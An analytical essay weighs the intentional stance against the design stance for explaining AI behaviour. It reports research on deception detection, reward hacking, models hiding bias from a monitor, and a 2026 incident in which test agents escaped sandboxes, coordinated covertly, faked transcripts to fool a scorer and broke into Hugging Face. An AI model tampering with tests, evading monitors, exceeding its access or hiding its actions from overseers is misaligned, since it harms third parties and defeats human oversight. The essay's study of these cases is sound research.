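Shanahan compared Bob, who tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple chatbot that gives her the same answer. Bob knows he is talking to Alice and that his answer will affect what she believes. He could check a map, ask someone or argue the point. The bare model at the core of the chatbot only estimates which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle,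 twinkle" is not knowing a fact about anything. Shanahan thought it at least made sense to ask whether the whole chatbot had beliefs, but he concluded that it did not, because it could not revise what it said in light of evidence from the world.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that when he writes that a model does not literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for it in situations where it would be appropriate for a person. He rejects some readers' interpretation that language models are merely next-word predictors and can never have beliefs. The word "belief" originally belongs to situations like one where someone goes to see whether a pot is full of water and comes back with the answer. A chatbot that only exchanges text cannot do this. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot come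 progressively closer, and Shanahan thinks we need less and less caution in speaking of their beliefs.

If having beliefs requires checking them against the world and adjusting to what is found, many current AI agents have a better claim to beliefs than the chatbots of 2022. A coding agent does this in a small way when it opens a file, finds that a function is missing and changes its next step. Shanahan would still urge some care, because such a system learned its language from text rather than by sharing a world with other speakers.

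### Desires and plans

Explaining an action takes a desire as well as a belief, and Frankish is much less willing to credit language models with desires. Dennett's method assigns a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. People need things from each other, so they want to inform, warn and persuade. A language model has no needs that it could meet by telling somebody something, so Frankish credits it with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text and has to produce replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear by the standards of human conversation. Models play imperfectly, especially on truth. On this account, the chatbot that invented two court decisions was making what seemed a good move in the game, not trying to please the lawyer.

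Frankish argues that we shouldn't say the same of people, because what they say fits into a great deal of other behaviour, and we need many desires to make sense of the whole. Someone who accepts that a brand of crackers contains an ingredient she avoids won't buy them. A chatbot does nothing further with the sentences it produces, but an AI agent may act on them by editing files or spending money, so Frankish's reasoning may justify crediting the agent with more desires. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a language agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and considers it a natural case for an interpretationist. Frankish could reply that the agent still doesn't need a party. That reply depends on his view that desires must come from needs, which is a stronger condition than predictive success.

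A critic might grant that a model has goals but deny that it can question them. Ken Archer, a philosopher who works at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, argue this in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (October 2026). They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story that earlier text began. A person whose plan keeps failing can ask whether the failures are technical obstacles or signs that the plan never made sense. By asking, people make the plan their own and become responsible for it. Archer and Suhendra think that a model cannot do this, and that tools, a body or the ability to learn from results would not be enough to change that.

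This argument is about responsibility more than belief. The intentional stance works on Dennett's mouse even though the mouse never questions its wish for cheese. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the claim. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that the right answer would help the user make a bioweapon, and asked for a single-letter reply. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that it was trying to disrupt the user's goal. This looks like an objection to the plot. Archer and Suhendra could reply that refusing a villain is itself a familiar plot, but if they count every objection as part of a plot, their description will fit whatever a model does.

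### Borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Searle held that people's thoughts are about things in their own right, whereas a machine's states are about things only because people treat them that way. Dennett answered with the example of a vending machine built to accept American quarters. If its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the same internal state comes to signal the local coin because the machine now has a different job. Dennett argued that human thoughts are no different, because their meaning comes from the functions for which natural selection shaped our brains. If he is right, a model's states and our thoughts both get their meaning from outside, so this does not show that the model lacks beliefs. Defenders of Searle's view have to explain how thoughts can have meaning in their own right, while defenders of Dennett's have to accept that there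 may be no final fact about what any of us means.

Lederman and Mahowald examine a version of Searle's idea in which a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the copier made it by accident, because whoever wrote the original page meant him. They show that this view can also explain how sentences nobody has written before have meaning. A model takes individual words from its training text and combines them intelligibly because it learned from intelligible text.

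New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody in the training text had called him that. Its meaning might instead come from the model's graders or builders, or from whoever wrote the prompt or read the reply. Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each. If it came from the builders, for example, the same model would produce meaningful text for a team that built it as a chatbot and meaningless text for a team that built it to measure the probability of sentences.

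Supposing that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is simpler, and it also predicts how the model will answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their evidence for this modest claim is limited to one reply from GPT-4 and a second task, in which a model draws a picture from typed characters and names its parts. They expected models to manage the second task but did not test this systematically.

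Other philosophers still require intentions for meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intention lie behind them, and that a model cannot plausibly have those intentions. An interpretationist would dispute that last claim, so the argument cannot settle the disagreement. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our dealings with chatbots as make-believe, in which we pretend that the output means something and can still learn from it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that Lederman and Mahowald found awkward, that the output can be true or false and gets its meaning from the intentions behind the design.

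### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretationists define belief and desire themselves this way, but Chalmers uses the definitions only to introduce new terms. He can therefore say that language models have quasi-beliefs and leave open whether these are real beliefs. Two engineers who disagree about whether a model can believe anything can still agree that it quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and predict from that which commands it will use.

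Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-attitudes are too easy to attribute. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used a few rules to turn its users' remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern model differ in more than degree, and thinks philosophers must eventually decide which quasi-beliefs are real.

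Dennett requires the intentional stance to help with prediction, which excludes most of ELIZA's supposed desires, since anyone who has read its rules can predict its behavior without them. Chalmers is more permissive. In his paper on interpretability, he allows that even a thermostat has "generalized" attitudes, namely a representation of the temperature and a goal of changing it. He sets this low threshold deliberately, because attributing such attitudes implies nothing about minds or moral standing. A model with quasi-beliefs may also have real beliefs, though the term is easily misread as ruling them out.

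### Why it is hard to say what a model believes

Even people who agree to speak of a model's beliefs may be unable to work out what they are. Smith and colleagues had this problem when looking for examples to test a deception detector on. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. An untrue answer is not enough to show this, since the model may be mistaken or repeating a trained response. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without considering what its owner will believe. An experimenter could test whether the dog is trying to deceive its owner by seeing if it changes its behaviour when the owner is plainly sceptical.

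Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's approach and reason from what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. We know roughly what animals want, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so both its beliefs and its desires are unknown. A chatbot can also act only by making statements. A person who lies may reveal what he really believes through his actions, but a chatbot can only make another statement, and it isn't obvious which of the two to trust.

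Role-play makes it harder to tell what a model believes. In one honesty test, the model is told it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House and must answer the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President everything was safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. The test counts this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed in the situation at all. When they asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always said it was Gemini.

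The researchers got a different result when they told Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. It was then very difficult to make Gemini give up the false identity, and they concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. The effect did not appear when they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen", so on their interpretation, a change of one or two words determined whether Gemini acquired a new belief or was only performing.

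Researchers can produce similar changes by altering a model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a Google model asked to act as a judge described itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI that emulates a judge. After the researchers steered that activity away from the model's usual assistant character, it described itself as the gavel and the scale of justice.

Such instability would be less of an objection if each conversation contained a different believer. Chalmers thinks we talk to a thread, a series of temporary runs of one or more models that pass a conversation from one to the next, rather than to the model or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that we talk to the separate runs instead, so a chat that switches from one model to another would involve two minds. On either view, Gemini as Qwen in one conversation and Gemini as itself in another could be two believers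 rather than one contradicting itself. But then we could not say without qualification what Gemini believes, which a developer testing it would want to know. Chalmers also thinks current models are consistent enough across many subjects for us to ascribe many quasi-beliefs to them.

Smith and colleagues considered two ways around the problem. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and an explicit plan to deceive is usually clear evidence. But a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that the model never puts into words. Researchers can also train a model on invented documents to give it a chosen belief. This does not always work, and checking whether the model has the belief is as uncertain as checking for any other belief.

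Agents provide more evidence about belief because they act as well as write. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a fault and then edits the test that would have revealed the fault, the edit is evidence about whether it believed its report. The evidence is not conclusive, because the agent may simply have learned during training that editing tests earns rewards.

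## Which stance predicts model behaviour better?

A coding agent that edits a test after reporting a fix may be hiding a failure or following a habit that training rewarded. We can come up with either explanation after seeing the edit, so neither has predicted anything yet.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the instructions change. Suppose the instructions now say that an honest report of failure is acceptable. An agent that was hiding a failure would have less reason to change the test, while one acting from habit should continue much as before. The explanations also lead to different repairs, one to the instructions and the other to the rewards. We can therefore judge a stance by whether it predicts behaviour nobody has seen yet, whether its predictions still hold when circumstances change, and whether the repairs it suggests work. It should also take less effort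 to use than the alternative.

Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that learned to assess loan applications by reinforcement learning. One copy summarised each application, and another decided from the summary. The training data favoured some nationalities, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may have been writing harshly about certain nationalities by reflex, without any awareness of why. Smith and colleagues expect a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could tell, and nobody has yet done it. They recommend putting a model into closely related situations that differ in what it has reason to believe, and measuring how its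 behaviour changes. If the loan model had a plan, for example, it should stop disguising its bias once it learns that the monitor is gone.

The intentional stance has a strong advantage when a machine is complicated, as with Dennett's chess computer, because it takes less effort to use. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives a more recent example in AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Se-dol. Lee had to predict its moves by treating it as a rational opponent, but one move still surprised him because it looked irrational.

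### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a system as a device if they give a rule that leads directly from what it observes to what it does. They describe it as an agent if they give a goal and assume that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. They then calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be under a weighted average of many device descriptions, *M*d, and under a similar average of agent descriptions, *M*g. If both kinds of description start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

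P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d).

The averaging penalises explanations that could fit any behaviour, because a large family of rules spreads its probability over many possible behaviours and gives little to the one that occurred.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chose each move based on its previous move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rule tables. Described as an agent, it wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

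| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9, as on the straight path to the magenta balloon, corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. A simple rule predicted the movements of the triangle that turned at walls far better than the explanation an observer might give, that it wanted to avoid them. The slow route to the blue balloon still counted as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach for any rule that looked only one square ahead.

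On the path that changed direction, the agent description scored 92.1 and lost to the device description when the triangle had to keep one goal throughout. It won easily once Orseau and colleagues allowed the triangle to change goals. People also explain a friend's odd behaviour by saying the friend changed their mind, and this can protect the intentional stance from failure by excusing any wrong prediction. In this test, each change of goal carries a probability penalty, so it improves the score only if the new goal predicts enough of the later steps.

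A thermostat can be described about equally well as a device or as an agent. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves is also purely reactive, but describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal can be stated in a few words.

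This comparison leaves out the design stance, the rival that matters most in the policy debate. Orseau and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore it, and a device in their sense has a rule but no function or history. Testing the design stance on a language model would require a third set of predictions, derived from how developers had trained the model.

### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does.

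To calculate it, they choose a goal and imagine a range of agents pursuing it, from hopeless to perfect. Each imaginary agent is as random as it can be at its level of success, so the calculation assumes nothing about it except its goal and its competence. They then find the one that best predicts the real system. The score is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln p(d) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here *d* is the action the system takes at a decision, *n* is the number of actions available, and p(*d*) is the probability that the imaginary agent would take the same action. The sum runs over all decisions, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and "max" selects the imaginary agent that best predicts that behaviour.

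Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best imaginary agent also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.9. On average, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's action is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325.

Random guessing gives each action a probability of one half, and ln ½ is −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). It also equals ln 2 minus the entropy, or unpredictability, of the mouse's choices. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, and one that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions, because more decisions can provide more evidence of a goal.

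A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because it avoids the cheese as reliably as the other mouse seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such cases a negative score. The score is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect, so Dennett's lectern scores zero for the goal of staying where it is.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure still counts a thermostat as goal-directed. By the same arithmetic, a thermostat that always switches the heating the right way would score 0.69 per decision, higher than the mouse that sometimes goes wrong. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat near even odds because they compared the goal with a simple rule, whereas MacDermott and colleagues compare it with chance, which a simple rule also beats. A score above zero is therefore a reason to think that a goal helps with prediction, but not that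 it helps more than knowing the design would.

The choice of goal can also make the score useless. Any system that always responds the same way looks perfectly goal-directed if we suppose its goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. A goal involving something the text can affect, such as whether a program passes its tests, would be more informative.

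Even a sensible choice of which goal to test for can mislead if the test conditions never vary. The program that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin would have earned a high score for pursuing the coin, as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score holds only for the situations tested, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the behaviour. For a language model, one such intervention is to change what it believes.

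### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A preference for pleasing the grader and a preference for doing what the developers intend produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two preferences by making them conflict.

They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that the automatic grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the code. The result is a difference between two rates:

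gap = R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A),

where R is how often the model uses style A. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked, never how an AI model behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

The researchers could have put the preferences in the prompt, but a model may not treat an odd claim there as true, or may treat the prompt as a test. In one selected transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a stated contrast between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user would like.

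Teaching a model about one party at a time was not enough either. In early trials, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. This was easy to explain for someone who already knew that the model wanted to please the leadership, but the experiment could no longer show whom it was trying to please. Teaching the model that two parties had opposing preferences solved most of this problem. The method then identified the right party for models trained to please the grader or the leadership. It was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

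The main experiment used four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. For each stage, the team trained 36 altered copies, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Over 14 sets of tasks, the models' preference for the grader grew from the early to the late stages. Their preferences in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later models had just become better at learning from documents.

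Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then discovered that it needed the tool to complete the task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. Copies of the late model broke the promise 87% of the time in the first group and 9% in the second. For copies of the early model, the figures were 40% and 24%. Results were similar in a second task, where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator.

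In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership considered any broken commitment a failure. It also reasoned that the grader would run the tests, which would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise, then broke it by using the tool. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so the rates are better evidence.

### What the experiment predicts from belief

The experiment comes close to the procedure Dennett described. The researchers gave the model a belief, assumed it might want the grader's approval, and predicted what it would do. Both copies read about both coding styles in roughly equal amounts, so any tendency to use a style just from reading about it should be similar in each. What they read differed mainly in whose preference each style was. To predict the code, one has to suppose that the model connects what it has learned about the grader with what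 it does next.

The strongest support for the intentional stance comes from models that Redwood Research had separately trained by rewarding code that passed tests, and which had learned to edit the test files. Someone who attributed only this habit to the models would have no reason to expect them to use loops differently after learning a grader's taste in loops, but someone who thought they had come to want the grader's approval would expect that change. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an altered version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

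However, belief alone predicted little. The early and late versions of o3 had read the same documents but behaved differently, so predicting their behaviour also requires knowing how much the grader's approval matters to each. Højmark and colleagues already expected o3's training to make later versions care more about the grader, since finding out what the grader wants helps on almost any task. They learned from this design-stance prediction where the intentional stance would work best.

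After training on the documents, the early model broke fewer promises than before, even when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task. This result does not obviously follow from the model's beliefs and desires. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty had made honesty more prominent in general. Their explanation depends on the content of the training text, regardless of what the model believed.

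The invented documents are also a weak point. Smith and colleagues note that this kind of training fails more often when the belief is implausible, and some of these beliefs were very implausible, such as that OpenAI's leaders insisted on one kind of loop. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model doubting the documents, but on some tasks the models often failed to recall them. The gap should usually shrink when a belief fails to take hold, so this problem is more serious for a study that finds no effect. This may be one reason vigji found none in Olmo 3. The rise over training also comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks.

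There is also some evidence from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers read the model's internal activity during training. The model represented easily exploited tasks differently from other tasks. When the researchers steered its activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So describing the model as thinking about its grader gave the researchers something to look for, and changing what they found had the expected effect.

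### Cheating that spreads

Redwood Research's models went from editing tests to taking a grader's taste in code into account. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic researchers published in November 2025, reported a more worrying spread. Højmark and colleagues cite it among work showing that models trained on overt reward hacking behave worse on prompts unlike any in that training. A developer who tolerates a few exploited tests may therefore get a model that misbehaves elsewhere.

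Anthropic's researchers attributed this to the model's picture of itself, and compared the model to Edmund, the villain of Shakespeare's *King Lear*. Others call Edmund base, and he decides to act that way. A model that learns to cheat at programming may likewise come to see itself as the sort of character that cheats, and behave like one in other settings. This explanation takes the intentional stance because it attributes to the model a belief about itself.

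It also suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer changes the training prompt to allow or even ask for the exploit. The model may still exploit the test and earn the reward, but it is now doing what it was told, so it has less reason to conclude that it is a cheat. Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as a partial success.

The same results have an explanation that does not mention self-image. When a grader rewards something the developers did not intend, each training step makes the model slightly less likely to do what they intend and slightly more likely to do whatever scores well. This change can extend beyond programming tasks. Traits that often accompany the rewarded answers can spread too, like the flattery in the arithmetic of trait hitchhiking. On this account, the new prompt works because it makes what the developers ask for match what the grader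 rewards, so training no longer pushes the model away from its instructions.

Both explanations predict that cheating will spread and that the new prompt will help, so neither result favours one over the other. Their predictions might differ about what happens later. If the new prompt prevents the model from ever adopting a bad self-image, the improvement should hold in most settings. If training has instead tied the bad behaviour to a particular kind of prompt, it may return when a similar prompt appears. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation can still leave undesirable behaviour, and cite *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), by Jan Dubiński and co-authors, on common interventions that hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. This fits the training explanation a little better. A defender of the self-image explanation could reply that a model may play different characters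 in different contexts, but would then have to say in advance which contexts bring out which character.

### Weatherby's objection

The comparison with Edmund annoyed Leif Weatherby, who wrote *Language Machines*, a book on language models. In his New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human* (2026), he asks why experts on computer programs talk about them as if they had souls. He objects to the word "cheating" and considers even "reward hacking" problematic.

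Weatherby accepts some human language about animals and machines. He says that his dog loves him, without supposing that it loves as people do, and he sees no harm in calling a chatbot "you". He objects to the picture of AI as out of control, which he thinks begins in the research itself and then spreads to headlines and policy recommendations. He argues that we cannot regulate the technology rationally if irresponsible language takes over.

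He is right that the comparison with Edmund assumes more than the prediction needs. Edmund resents his treatment and decides how to respond to it. We can expect a model that exploits tests to misbehave elsewhere without attributing resentment or a decision to it, and a reader who learns of the result through the comparison may mistake both for findings. But the finding that bad behaviour spreads is about what models do, and it still holds if we say "exploiting the test" instead of "cheating". A developer who rejected the finding along with the metaphor would be worse at predicting how the next model will behave.

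Weatherby's own view of language may offer a better use for Edmund. The blog Robots for the Rest of Us summarises his book as arguing that language models produce meaningful language without minds or intentions, and that we should study what they reveal about the culture that shaped them. The training text contains many stories in which someone who cheats once goes on to do worse. A model trained on them might continue that pattern after being rewarded for an exploit, as it would any other familiar plot. Edmund would then serve as an example of the training data, in an explanation that belongs to the design stance. Researchers could test that explanation by changing the stories in the training text, which is a more definite proposal than the metaphor alone offers.

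### Which stance did the predicting?

In the cipher and word-list experiments in *Embers of Autoregression*, it was the design stance that predicted the results. In the study of beliefs about graders, the intentional stance predicted how two copies of the same model would differ, and the design stance predicted that the difference would grow with training. In Anthropic's study of cheating, both stances make the same predictions about the main results, so those results alone don't favour either stance.

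The effort was less one-sided here than in the AlphaGo example. Saying that a model wants to please its grader takes no effort, but to check this, Højmark and colleagues had to invent opposing worlds, write thousands of documents about each and train 36 altered copies for every stage of o3. Their prediction from the design stance required knowing only that o3 had spent more and more time being rewarded by graders, but it did not specify how large the effect would be or what a particular copy would do when it had to choose between a promise and a task.

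## How does each stance explain the break-in at Hugging Face?

Højmark and colleagues could train two copies of a model that differed in a single belief and compare them. Someone investigating an accident has only one sequence of events to study and has to work out what would have changed it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Writers soon explained the break-in from both stances, drawing largely on the same two reports.

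### The incident

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

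The sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and agents began leaving each other notes on it. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced the first request to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file and asked others to upload it. On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and the board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic took the server down, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the board. It then blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

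Agents were reaching the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July. That evening an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and a new board grew up around it. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they got into the company's live systems and copied private data and code.

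Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack. It had shut down the research models by 23 July, except for one checkpoint (a saved version), which it found and shut down on 29 July.

### What the agents were after

METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and agents given those tasks looked for a general way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, which was enough for full marks because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way.

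The belief was wrong but reasonable. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the benchmark's published code does include such a check.

Someone who knew only how OpenAI scored the test would have expected the agents to submit the flag and stop. Instead they carried on for days. They built easier versions of the programs they had to attack, learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, and persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to risk their tasks to find out how the scorer worked. To explain this, we have to know what the agents believed about the scorer.

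METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, and learning how the scorer worked seems to have mattered more to them than stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. When METR's software picked a single main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

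OpenAI said more simply that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions. METR's version fits the events better because the agents could already generate any flag they needed and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The counts are weak evidence. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the motives, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so it may well have overstated the purpose and coordination in the transcripts. The false belief about the scorer is better supported, because the agents in the incident discussed it at length on the board and organised several days of work around it.

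### Compression and counterfactuals

The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends this kind of explanation because it describes the behaviour more briefly and because it predicts what the agents would have done in other circumstances, which researchers can test. The first reason is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern. Faking a transcript, crashing a target program and breaking into another company have little in common as sequences of commands, but they make sense together if we say that the agents wanted a pass and thought a suspicious scorer stood in the way.

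The description doesn't explain why the agents put great effort into disguising their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. A scorer that read the full transcripts would have seen that reasoning too. METR was not sure why the agents left it undisguised. It suggested, as one possibility, that they may have learned that scorers ignore written reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the intentional stance explains why the agents tampered with their transcripts, and their training explains why they left the reasoning alone.

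If the agents wanted to get past a scorer that they thought read transcripts, then telling them that it checked only the flag should have led them to submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. If training had made them probe whatever systems they could reach, telling them this should have made much less difference. METR could not test this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. An experimenter could still run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

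The transcripts contain some natural variation of this kind. One agent planned to tamper with the scoring process, but dropped the plan after estimating that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in over 20%. Another, which coordinated much of the cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When the agents it had sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may just have run out of budget.

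METR found that other agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. Someone using Dennett's method to predict their behavior would have to assume they were less rational or credit them with a general wish to explore. Adding more such wishes makes the explanation a less compact summary of the agents' behavior.

### How human were they?

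The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of "civilizations", which started a quarrel over vocabulary. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, took the side of human comparisons because he thinks they predict better. He lists four things that a human-like picture explains without further theory:

- agents let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves
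- they worked on things that helped only the group
- planners emerged and gave orders to others
- some agents argued or refused

Like Dennett, whom he cites, he holds that none of this requires a claim about consciousness.

The transcripts support much of this list. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left, or that expected to fail because they had already seen the flag. One recruit agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

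The agents differed from a crowd of people in two ways, though. If more than a thousand people kept remarking that what they were doing was out of bounds, one would expect a few to tell somebody. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. People who share the benefits of common work also tend to leave some of it to others. METR noticed no such free-riding, and many agents joined a project without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.

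The models' training could explain why they helped so readily. OpenAI teaches its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed old training runs after the incident, it found that models had sometimes set up unofficial channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. In one of the research model's training runs, serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply as training went on. A model trained this way might well help any agent it encountered, without first calculating what it would gain.

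OpenAI found the pattern only afterwards, so it isn't a successful prediction. But Goedecke does not consider this kind of explanation. He compares the human-like picture with the "stochastic parrot", the view that a model merely recombines its training text, and says that anyone who expects a parrot trained on human writing to act like a human already agrees with him. On those terms, any behaviour learned from human text counts as support for the human-like picture, even if someone could have predicted it from the text itself.

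Goedecke also denies that his view excuses OpenAI. He writes that if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to show that the interns lacked minds before blaming the company.

### What OpenAI built and decided

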